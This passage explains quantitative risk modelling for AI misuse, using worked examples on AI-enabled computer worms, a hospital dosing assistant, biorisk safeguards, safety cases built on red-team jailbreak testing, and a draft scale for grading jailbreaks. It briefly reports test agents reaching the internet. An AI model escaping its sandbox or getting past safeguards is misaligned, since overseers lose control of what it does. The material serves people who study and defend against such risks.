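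The three estimates could all be too high or too low together if they share an error. If one optimistic pharmacist supplied all three, and her optimism affected each equally, 1.25 to 80 would be the right range. A simulation that draws each input separately assumes the inputs are independent, just as the simple product does, and more draws do not correct this.

The average of the 10,000 results is about 13, while the median is 10. The average is higher because no result can fall below zero, but a few reach 40 or 50. The gap between mean and median can be far greater when a quantity is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large values make up much of the total, as with the damage from computer worms.

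### A risk model of computer worms

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, so the attacker does not have to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the economic damage from worms that destroy or lock data, and how much AI could add to it. Halstead and Righetti work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

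#### The base rate

Halstead and Righetti start from past attacks. Since 2009, two such worms have each caused at least $1 billion in damage: WannaCry, at about $1 billion, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion. Two attacks in roughly 16 years is a rate of about 13 per cent a year. The total damage of $11 billion averages $0.7 billion a year, which they describe as on the order of $1 billion.

Two events are too few to give a precise rate, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about one attack in 66 years to one in just over two years. The attacks also weren't independent, because they happened within months of each other in 2017 and both used attack code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency that April. Counting leaks instead of attacks would halve the frequency. NotPetya alone accounts for ten-elevenths of the damage figure.

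The median yearly damage over these 16 years is zero, because 15 of them had no such attack, but the mean is $0.7 billion. A company planning for a typical year could use the median and ignore worms, but an insurer that did so would eventually go bankrupt.

#### Capability and willingness

Halstead and Righetti also built a model, because we cannot learn from history what would happen if AI made worms easier to create. They divide attackers into five classes, from lone hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate the probability that its members could launch a major worm within a year (capability) and the probability that at least one would do so if able (willingness). They multiply the two, combine the results across classes with the formula for alternatives, and multiply the combined probability by the damage from an attack. They model only the first major attack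 in a year, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

They find that one task, writing an unusually powerful kind of attack code, is much harder than the rest of the work. They therefore estimate capability by multiplying the chance that a class of attackers can write this code by the chance that it could do everything else once it had the code. They base willingness on past behaviour where they can. For example, one destructive worm by a leading state in 26 years suggests a chance of about 4 per cent a year, and they settle on 3 per cent. They think it almost certain that at least one of perhaps a million hobbyists would be willing.

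Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters also gave estimates in a survey. For each group, the table multiplies the median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. The results are approximate because a product of medians is not exactly the median of the products.

| Class of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lone professional | 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
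| Team of 10 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 11% |
| State-level team of 100 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one class attacks | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The totals differ by a factor of nine, and the groups disagree even more about who the attacker would be. The experts attribute most of the risk to leading states. The superforecasters attribute nearly half to teams of ten, because they estimate a 90 per cent chance that at least one such team would be willing to attack. Halstead and Righetti put that chance at 4 per cent, arguing that criminal groups avoid the attention a global worm would bring. One group abandoned a worm in 2008 because it had spread too widely to use safely.

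The historical record is evidence that the experts' total is too high. If the chance of an attack were 38 per cent a year, the chance of attacks in two or fewer years out of 16 would be only about 3 per cent, and the record shows attacks in just one. The total could still be right if states have become more willing to attack since then, but only four experts answered these questions, so one unusual answer could have moved the median a lot.

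#### Damage

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a major worm would cause $1 billion to $150 billion in damage. They base the upper end on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, which range from $85 billion to $193 billion. Their own simplest extrapolations from WannaCry reached $3 trillion. They rejected the highest figures because a worm that spread for longer would give defenders more time to respond, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail.

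If $1 billion to $150 billion is the 90 per cent range of a lognormal distribution, the median attack costs $12 billion but the mean is $39 billion. About 18 per cent of attacks would cost more than $50 billion, and they would account for over 70 per cent of the expected damage. Elsewhere in their report, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $100 billion. If that is also the 90 per cent range of a lognormal distribution, the median nearly triples to $32 billion, but the mean is almost unchanged at $40 billion.

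The mean also depends on attacks so large that they may be impossible. A lognormal distribution with this range puts 5 per cent of attacks above $150 billion, and these account for nearly half of the expected damage, even though there is the least evidence about them. If no attack could cost more than $150 billion, the mean would fall from $39 billion to about $23 billion.

#### What AI could add

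The AI scenario removes the main bottleneck by supposing that a study finds the best AI models let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write the powerful attack code within three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti also assume that these models have no safeguards, that anyone can download them, and that defenders gain nothing from AI. They estimate that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

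A rough check gives a similar order of magnitude. Before the change, lone professionals contribute almost nothing to expected damage. If a quarter of them can write the code, and the paper's other estimates for this class stay the same (8 per cent for the remaining work and 85 per cent for willingness), their yearly probability of an attack rises to 1.7 per cent. At a mean damage of $23 billion to $39 billion, that adds about $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion a year in expected damage. Better-resourced attackers would benefit too, which could plausibly bring the total above $1 billion.

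For each group of estimators, the upper end of the 90 per cent interval for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the lower end.

### Asking about the outcome directly

Halstead and Righetti also asked the experts and superforecasters about the final outcome directly, without using the model. They asked first for the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and then for the probabilities of different amounts of total damage from worms that year. They calculated expected damage from the second set of answers, and respondents could adjust the result.

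| Question | Group | Without further AI progress | With the bottleneck removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion attack | Experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| Chance of a $10 billion attack | Superforecasters | 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected total damage | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| Expected total damage | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

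The answers to the first question fit the model reasonably well. The experts' probability rises by about 29 percentage points. Since each such attack costs at least $10 billion, that adds at least $2.9 billion a year in expected cost. The superforecasters' rise of 10 points adds at least $1 billion.

Halstead and Righetti distrusted the baselines from the second question, which are about ten times the historical average, and gave them less weight than their other estimates. The historical figure leaves out smaller attacks, which might explain some of the gap. But it includes the largest attacks, which should cause most of the damage because worms spread exponentially.

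The experts' answers suggest that the baselines are so high because of small probabilities given to very large damage. The median expert gave a 20 per cent probability to total damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.095 per cent probability to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. At the midpoint of each range, the first adds about $0.1 billion to the expected damage and the second about $5 billion, so a probability below 1 in 1,000 contributes several times as much as all the worms in the historical record. Few people can tell from experience whether such a probability should be 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, but the choice changes this part of the expected damage tenfold.

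The increases are more consistent than the baselines, with every row between three and five times. This may be partly because a person who overestimates the damage from a worm probably does so both with and without AI, so the error cancels when one figure is divided by the other. The error does not cancel in the marginal risk, which is the difference between the two figures. A tripling adds $2 billion a year to a baseline of $1 billion, but $20 billion to a baseline of $10 billion.

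#### Is the model worth building?

Breaking a harm into steps may seem unnecessary if experts can estimate the total directly, and some critics argue that it makes the estimate worse. A cybersecurity expert who thinks about total damage can consider that profitable attacks attract more attackers, that companies spend more on defence after heavy losses, and that governments may intervene. A model with fixed inputs leaves this out. If AI doubles the success rate of attacks, such a model doubles the damage. But if the extra profit also doubles the number of attempts, the damage quadruples, and if companies then halve the success rate, the damage falls back to double.

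Murray and colleagues accept part of this criticism. An expert may know from experience how often attackers get into a certain kind of network without being able to list every way they do it, and a model built from such a list will miss some. Experts answering narrow questions may also each imagine a different attack, so the combined figures describe no attack that could happen. Critics add that agreement on the narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree on every step but still disagree on the total, they disagree about the structure of the model, and the analyst has settled that dispute by choosing one structure.

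The main argument for estimating the steps separately is that an expert who gives only a total is also using a model, but nobody else can inspect it. Two experts who give totals of 41 and 15 per cent may disagree about states, criminals or the quality of defences, or may have different events in mind. Narrow questions are easier to word precisely and often easier to answer. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which a developer needs to know to decide what to test. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a question down sometimes improves accuracy, but that simple models usually forecast as well as complex ones when data are sparse. They therefore use only three quantities for each class of attacker.

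In the survey, neither approach was clearly better. Direct questions produced believable answers about the probability of one kind of event but unbelievable ones about total damage, while the model's baseline for the experts looks too high. Using both is worthwhile because a large gap between their results shows that something needs explaining. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of answers came from the same small pool of respondents, who had all read the same 16-page summary of the danger. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report.

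### Finding the input to measure next

Sensitivity analysis tests how much the result depends on each input. The simplest version changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. The table shows this for the worm model, starting from the authors' medians and replacing one of them with a figure from the survey.

| Change | Yearly probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Willingness of teams of 10: from 4% to 90% | 6% |
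| State-level teams of 100 able to write the code: from 33% to 70% | 6% |
| Willingness of state-level teams of 100: from 4% to 57% | 21% |
| Willingness of state-level teams of 1,000: from 3% to 35% | 34% |

The willingness of leading states affects the combined figure most, although disagreement is widest about the willingness of teams of ten. Few such teams could launch a worm at present, so their willingness has little effect on the figure.

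Marginal risk depends on different inputs. Leading states already have a 95 per cent chance of being able to write the code, so AI can add at most 5 points. Even if the chance that they are willing to attack is 35 per cent, that raises their chance of an attack by less than 2 points. AI could add much more for state-level teams of 100. If it made all of them able to write the code, their chance of an attack would rise from 1.3 to 4 per cent using the authors' estimate of willingness, and from 19 to 57 per cent using the experts'. An analyst advising on the release of a new AI model should therefore spend more time on these second-tier states than on the leading ones.

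Some inputs are very hard to learn about, so the most influential input is not always the best one to measure. For example, no laboratory test can show whether a government would release a worm, but a developer could run a trial before releasing an AI model to see how many moderately skilled hackers can write the worm's code with its help. The trial might be the better use of money even if its result moved the estimate less.

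Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that depend on several inputs changing together. Raising the willingness of lone professionals from 85 to 99 per cent has no visible effect today, because almost none of them are able, but it would matter if AI made many of them able. An analyst can catch such effects by checking which inputs tend to be high when the result is high in the Monte Carlo draws, where all the inputs vary together.

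### When the model itself is wrong

The range from a simulation covers uncertainty about the inputs. It assumes that the model has the right structure, and that may be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this matters most when the calculated probability is very small. An argument for a low probability can fail because the underlying theory is wrong, because the model leaves something out or because somebody made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

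P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

A risk model supplies only the first term on the right, P(X, given A). In the example of the five steps, an analyst who assumed independence would report 1 in 100,000. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the common cause exists after all, in which case the true figure is 3.3 per cent. The overall probability is then:

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.033 ≈ 0.0017

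That is about 1 in 600. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so narrowing the ranges of the five inputs would hardly change it. The same possibility changes a large estimate proportionally much less. If a sound model gives 40 per cent and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is wrong, the overall probability is still between 38 and 43 per cent.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that the chance of an error in a safety argument can be far larger than the probability the argument produces. Anyone who reports a risk of one in a billion is therefore also claiming to be almost certain that the argument contains no serious mistake. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that physicists had argued had only a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. They did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

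The formula is hard to use because nobody can measure either P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound, or the probability of disaster if it is. A determined pessimist could pick figures that make any activity look unacceptable. The formula is more useful for deciding what to work on next. Once the chance of a flawed argument accounts for most of the risk estimate, a second argument that rests on different assumptions will reduce the estimate more than better data for the first. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the most likely flaw is in an assumption they share, that chance stays close to 1 per cent.

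The worm model makes several assumptions that could be wrong. One is that all attackers in a class are equally capable, so a capability of 0.1 per cent for lone professionals means a 1 in 1,000 chance that every one of them can write the code. More likely, a few can and most cannot. If there are 50,000 such hackers and their skill is unrelated to their willingness to attack, allowing for these differences would roughly double the chance of an attack by this class. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

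Two other assumptions could matter more. Expert reviewers suggested that attackers might do similar damage without the powerful code that the model assumes they need. If so, AI could raise the risk before it passes the test that Halstead and Righetti propose. The model also leaves out defenders' use of AI to find and repair flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to gain more in the first weeks or months after a release, because users take time to install repairs, but they consider the longer-term effect unclear. The added $1 billion to $10 billion a year could therefore be too high for a period in which defenders catch up, and the 90 per cent intervals do not allow for that possibility.

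## Estimating how much a remedy would reduce the harm

An analyst can use a risk model to estimate the effect of a remedy, such as a software check, a limit on who can use a system, or a law. The analyst finds the step the remedy acts on, estimates how much the remedy would change the figure for that step, and recalculates the total. The reduction in harm is the drop in the total, minus any harm that the remedy causes or moves elsewhere. The analyst can then weigh this reduction against the remedy's cost and the benefits people lose because of it.

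### An automatic check for the hospital assistant

Suppose the hospitals are considering software that checks every answer from the assistant and blocks doses that look wrong. In a test, it catches 80 per cent of known errors. At that rate, 100 of the 500 dangerous answers a year would still reach clinicians. If clinicians still missed 1 in 10 of those, serious harms would fall from 10 a year to 2.

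But the software may mostly catch errors that clinicians would catch too. Suppose the check catches only 40 per cent of the 50 errors that clinicians miss. That leaves 30 missed errors and 6 serious harms a year. The check still catches 80 per cent of all errors, but clinicians would have noticed 380 of those 400 anyway. This could happen if the check caught every tenfold overdose and every confusion of pounds with kilograms, but only 10 of the 40 normal-looking doses for patients with failing kidneys that clinicians miss.

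A narrower check might do better. Suppose another program only compares doses with the patient's latest kidney test, and catches 90 per cent of the kidney errors, including 90 per cent of those that clinicians miss. It would score 54 per cent (270 of 500) on the test used for the first program. But it would stop 36 of the 50 errors that clinicians miss, leaving about 3 serious harms a year, fewer than the first program would leave despite its higher score.

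Side effects can reduce the benefit further. Suppose the broader check also blocks 1 per cent of correct answers, causing about 10,000 false alarms a year, and one of those alarms delays an urgent drug long enough to cause serious harm. Suppose also that some clinicians get tired of the alarms and take a tenth of their questions to a public chatbot, whose answers cause 20 serious harms per million questions.

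| What the estimate includes | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|
| No check | 10 |
| Check catches 80% of all errors, clinicians miss 1 in 10 of the rest | 2 |
| Check catches only 40% of the errors clinicians miss | 6 |
| A false alarm delays an urgent drug | 7 |
| A tenth of the questions move to a public chatbot | 8.3 |

If the check costs $500,000 a year, preventing each serious harm costs $62,500 by the first calculation and about $290,000 by the last. At five minutes each, the false alarms would also take up more than 800 hours of clinicians' time a year.

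### Layered safeguards

A new safeguard prevents only the harms that all the others would have missed. If nobody else checked the assistant's answers and one error in five harmed a patient, the software would cut serious harms from 100 a year to 20, preventing 80. With clinicians already checking, it prevents 4, before counting side effects. A supplier could truthfully advertise the figure of 80, even though it doesn't apply to hospitals where clinicians check the answers.

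The hospitals should therefore test a new layer on errors that the existing layers miss. These are harder to collect, because someone has to find them afterwards. If there were 50 in a year and the new layer caught 20 of them, the 95 per cent interval for its catch rate would be 28 to 54 per cent. The remaining harm could then be about 5 to 7 cases a year. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results would be quicker, but it would assume that the layers are independent.

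Layers can also weaken one another. Clinicians miss 30 of the 100 dangerous answers that get past the software if they stay as careful as before. If they come to rely on the software and miss 50, there are 10 serious harms a year, as many as there were without it.

People who want to misuse a system react to safeguards, which further complicates the estimate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of AI models, measures how often safeguards against helping with chemical weapons fail within one attempt. In November 2026, the rate was 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are useful for comparing the two sets of safeguards, but Astra's don't necessarily prevent 98.6 per cent of the harm, because someone who fails can try again or turn to a different model. If a developer improves its safeguards,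 some misuse may move to a competitor's model, so total harm would fall by less than the harm involving the developer's own model.

### Three ways to release a model that can help build worms

In their survey on computer worms, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to compare three policies for releasing AI that enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the powerful attack code.

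Under open release, anyone can download the model without safeguards. Under restricted access, people can use it only through the developer's service, which refuses requests for attack code and has protections against attempts to bypass those refusals. The third policy gives defenders a head start. For four months, the public gets the restricted version while four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get the full one. After that, the model is released openly.

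The median expert and the median superforecaster both judged that a worm causing over $10 billion in damage would be less likely under either restricted access or the head start than under open release. Participants disagreed widely about how much less likely, and some expected only a small effect. They had no clear consensus on which policy would work best.

Respondents thought restricted access would mostly stop less skilled attackers. The developer could look for suspicious patterns of use, but would struggle to tell attackers from legitimate security researchers. Many also worried that a sophisticated group could steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell attack code to others.

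The effect of such a policy depends on which attackers cause the risk. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the AI would raise the yearly chance of a major worm from about 4 per cent to 6 per cent, with the whole increase coming from lone professionals. If restricted access prevented nine in ten of those professionals' attacks but had no effect on states, the total would fall to about 4.5 per cent, a reduction of only a quarter. Someone who expects most worms to come from states will expect an even smaller reduction.

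The main doubt was whether a four-month head start is long enough. Defenders may have many flaws to repair, and users must then install the repairs. Halstead and Righetti think that, for widely used software, it plausibly takes two weeks to three months for 90 per cent of installations to happen. A flaw repaired in the first month would therefore be mostly closed by the open release, but one repaired in the fourth month could still be open on many computers. Companies can also use AI to remove flaws before they sell new software, but Halstead and Righetti expect that benefit to begin only after 6 to 12 months. Some respondents argued that the eventual open release would cancel the advantage, because attackers could keep using the model for years.

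Restricting access also keeps the model's full abilities from most defenders, a drawback that a count of prevented attacks leaves out. Whether this outweighs the obstacle to attackers depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, which Halstead and Righetti consider unclear in the long run. The survey is reasonable evidence that both policies would help, but weak evidence about how much, because each round had only 17 to 21 respondents and the survey ended in January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview showed how quickly models were improving at writing attack code.

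### Forecasts of safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

A larger survey from 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, did produce figures for the effect of remedies. The respondents were 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, both without conditions and on the assumption that AI had reached certain capabilities or that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

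| Situation | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

One set of measures requires the most advanced AI models to stay under their developers' control, with protections against attempts to bypass their safeguards. The other is a legal requirement in major economies for companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. The two sets act on different steps of the pathway, limiting the help a person can get from AI and the materials they can obtain. Together they reduce the estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, which removes 68 per cent of the total risk and 89 per cent of the part that AI added.

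The second percentage is less certain than it looks, because screening would also stop people who don't use AI and so lower the baseline. If screening alone lowered the baseline from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent (an invented figure), AI would still add 0.2 points with the safeguards in place, not the 0.1 implied by the table. A fair comparison would assume the same screening law with and without AI.

The 0.4 per cent also assumes that both sets of safeguards are in place. If there were a 30 per cent chance of that, and the risk otherwise stayed at 1.25 per cent, the expected risk would be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.25, or about 1 per cent. A government deciding whether to pass the law can use the conditional forecast directly, but someone predicting the risk in 2028 also has to account for the chance that the safeguards won't be in place.

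Nobody can check forecasts this small against a record of similar epidemics. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because it is obvious how each remedy would work.

Blocking AI's help at one step will usually reduce the final harm by a smaller proportion than it reduces success at that step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial of novices found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. If they are right, a safeguard that removed the whole uplift would cut novices' success at the laboratory work by four-fifths but the likelihood of an outbreak by half, because the laboratory work is only part of what a person has to accomplish.

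### Safety cases

A developer has to combine such evidence to decide whether to release a model. Engineers in defence and other industries make similar decisions using a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for AI misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't give dangerous help. Once a model can give such help, the developer needs the second kind, an argument that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

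*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The case's main claim is that the assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. This depends on narrower claims, for example that the tests resemble real misuse, that the developer will respond quickly if the safeguards weaken, and that no other pathway matters. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see which part of the argument to challenge.

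#### From a safeguard test to a yearly risk

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long this takes. Some safeguards are easier to test separately. For instance, the developer does not ban red-team accounts in the main test, but adds the delay a ban would have caused. The result is a curve showing how much time the safeguards add for any number of requests.

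The next step is to convert that delay into harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk *R* as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the probability of success after investing time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Safeguards change only *p(t)*. If a person makes *Q* requests a month, *r* requests take r/Q months without safeguards, and the safeguards add E(r) months. The person then needs longer to reach the same chance of success:

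p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

In the invented example below, safeguards triple the time needed to make the same progress. Someone who spends three months with safeguards therefore gets as far as someone who spends one month without them.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
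| 3 months | 25% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 9 months | 5% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

With 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the expected annual harm is about $3 million without AI, $22 million with an unprotected assistant and $6 million with a protected one. The marginal risk is therefore about $19 million a year for the unprotected assistant and $3 million for the protected one. If the developer has set a limit of $5 million a year on marginal risk, it can release only the protected version.

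Safeguards that hold on release day may fail later, when far more people have access. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and commits to correcting any problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden loss of all safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because people need time to use the help they get. They chose the one-month period arbitrarily, and it would be far too long for a harm that someone could cause within days.

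The same formula also works for remedies outside the model. Better defences that halved the damage from each success would reduce the expected harm with the protected assistant from about $6 million to $3 million a year, the same as before the assistant existed. A developer could count this reduction in its favour only if the defences were in place, and could claim to have caused it only if they would not have existed without the model.

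#### Where the calculation is weakest

Testing safeguards doesn't show how many people will attempt to cause the harm, how long they will persist or how much damage they will do. These figures come from expert judgement, and the result is proportional to two of them. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

They also list six assumptions and say that some are false, though a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One is that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. In practice, an assistant might encourage more people to try. If its release doubled the attempts in the invented example to 200, the marginal risk would rise from $3 million to about $9 million a year, well above the limit, even though the safeguards were no weaker.

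Another assumption is that attempts are independent. In practice, one person who finds a weakness can tell everyone else, so the most successful member of the red team may be a better guide to the risk than the average member. The calculation also covers only novices with less than $30,000. The claim that the assistant adds no serious risk through experts, organised groups or other pathways needs separate evidence, which in the example is experts' assessment of capability tests.

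A developer can allow for all this by overestimating the risk at every step, but these overestimates multiply, and the developer may withhold a useful product for no good reason. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many false alarms would burden companies unnecessarily. The case is most useful for comparing options and for finding out which assumption the decision depends on.

### Ranking safeguard failures

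Between full recalculations, developers need a quick way to decide which failures to repair first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft scale for rating cases in which users get past a model's safeguards against hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, raters give each failure four scores from 0 to 3. Two scores rate severity, based on how much capability the user gains and how many kinds of attack that capability covers. The other two rate likelihood, based on how easy the failure is to discover and how easy it is to use. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

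The gain in capability matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can move the rating. It resembles a marginal risk because it includes only what a user could not already do with existing tools or models. The scores are ranks, like those in failure mode and effects analysis. They can place a widespread, serious failure above a trivial one, but they don't measure how many attacks a repair would prevent.

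The baseline also rises as other models improve. A failure that scores 3 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028 because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This scoring makes sense for deciding what to repair, but total harm could rise every year even if each new failure adds little to what attackers can already get.

### Choosing a tolerable level

Even with a perfect estimate of the remaining harm, someone must still decide whether it is low enough. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a miner's death, courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the hospitals value preventing one serious harm at $1 million. A precaution that costs $1.5 million a year and prevents one serious harm a year would fail an ordinary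 cost-benefit comparison, but this rule would probably still require it. The rule probably wouldn't require the same precaution if it cost $20 million a year.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive combined the rule with limits based partly on risks that people already accept. For a member of the public, it treated a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. If the hospitals treat 200,000 patients a year, 10 serious harms a year is 1 for every 20,000 patients. Even if every harm were fatal, the risk would be in the middle band, so the hospitals could keep using the assistant but would have to consider further precautions.

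Limits on individual risk do not work for catastrophes. If the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people rises by 0.95 percentage points, each person's yearly risk of death, averaged over 8 billion people, rises by about 1 in 8 million, which is well inside the "broadly acceptable" band. The Executive therefore suggested a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. For one major industrial activity, the yearly chance of such an accident should be no more than 1 in 5,000. The extra epidemic risk is nearly 50 times that limit.

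Some people object to any fixed threshold. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept risks only in return for benefits and in comparison with their alternatives. On this view, the hospitals should ask whether another option would be better overall, not whether 6 serious harms a year is below a limit. A limit can also encourage developers to stop improving once they are just below it. And if ten developers each stay just under a limit of $5 million a year, together they can add nearly $50 million of harm a year.

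Supporters of limits reply that a company can nearly always describe a profitable release as better overall. A limit chosen in advance is harder to argue away, and outsiders can check whether the company has kept to it, as regulators do in aviation. The British approach combines both views by setting an upper limit and still requiring improvement below it.

AI companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities rather than harm, and even capability thresholds are hard to choose, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges for cyberattacks. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) states that deciding which trade-offs between risks and benefits are acceptable requires public discussion and input from a wide range of people. At present, a developer that sets its own limit decides how much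 risk other people bear.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough to apply the British rule. In the epidemic survey, experts estimated that the safeguards would lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, or at least 850 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, preventing them would be worth $8.5 billion a year. If the experts overestimated the effect tenfold, it would still be worth $850 million a year. A screening law that cost $100 million a year would be justified even if it provided only a quarter of that reduced benefit. Keeping the most advanced models under their developers' control is harder to judge, because it would prevent whatever research, competition and defensive work open models would have made possible, and the survey did not estimate that loss.

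## Checking an estimate against later events

The hospitals can check their estimate of 10 serious harms a year by introducing the assistant and counting the harms. Nobody can check a 4 per cent yearly chance of a major computer worm this way, because most years would pass without one even if the true chance were several times higher. Jackson and colleagues call comparing a risk model with later outcomes retrospective validation. They point out that nobody can show a model to be accurate without it, yet the purpose of modelling a catastrophe is to avoid the outcome. Analysts therefore look for parts of an estimate that they can check sooner.

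### What events reveal before the harm

Earlier steps in a pathway happen more often than the harm, so errors in their estimated rates show up sooner. The table gives the hospitals' expected counts for the first month, and the counts to expect if the assistant makes twice as many dangerous errors as estimated.

| Step | Estimate for a year | Expected in a month | Expected if errors are twice as common |
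|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 500 | 42 | 83 |
| Missed by clinicians | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| Serious harms | 10 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Chance alone would typically move the first count by about 6, so a pharmacist who audited every answer would notice the doubling in errors within a month. The pharmacist would learn almost nothing from counting harms over the same month, because the chance of seeing none is 43 per cent if the estimate is right and 19 per cent if errors are twice as common.

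Checking each step also exposes errors that cancel out. Ten serious harms in a year could come from 1,000 dangerous answers of which clinicians missed only 1 in 20. The total would match the estimate, but the hospitals would have misjudged both how often the assistant gives dangerous answers and how often their staff miss them, and they might spend money on training when they needed better software.

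A precursor is an event that completes part of the pathway to a harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that engineers can use a risk study to judge how serious a real fault was, such as a broken emergency pump. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that calls for emergency cooling, and two independent pumps that each fail 1 time in 100. The yearly chance of losing all cooling is 1 in 10 million. If one pump was broken for six months, the chance of losing all cooling during those months was 1/2,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 200,000, which is as much risk as the plant should run in 50 years. If inspectors kept finding such faults, the figure of 1 in 10 million would be too low, even though no accident had happened.

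Precursors can test AI risk models in the same way. A risk model that gave OpenAI's test agents a negligible chance of reaching the internet would have failed in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach.

Trials offer another partial check. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result of an uplift trial with the risk model's estimate for the step it tests before adding the result to the model. Once analysts have adjusted an input to fit a trial, they can't use the same trial to check whether the input was right.

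### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts that resolve within a year or two provide evidence about the people who make them. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 20 per cent probability happen about 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. For *N* questions, with pᵢ the probability given to event *i* and oᵢ equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

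Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table compares two invented forecasters on the same ten events, two of which happened.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 20% for all ten | 2 of 10 | 0.16 |
| Dev | 70% for three, 5% for seven | 2 of the three, none of the seven | 0.07 |

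Both are about as well calibrated as anyone could show with ten questions. Dev scores better because he also distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones, which is more useful to someone deciding where to put a safeguard.

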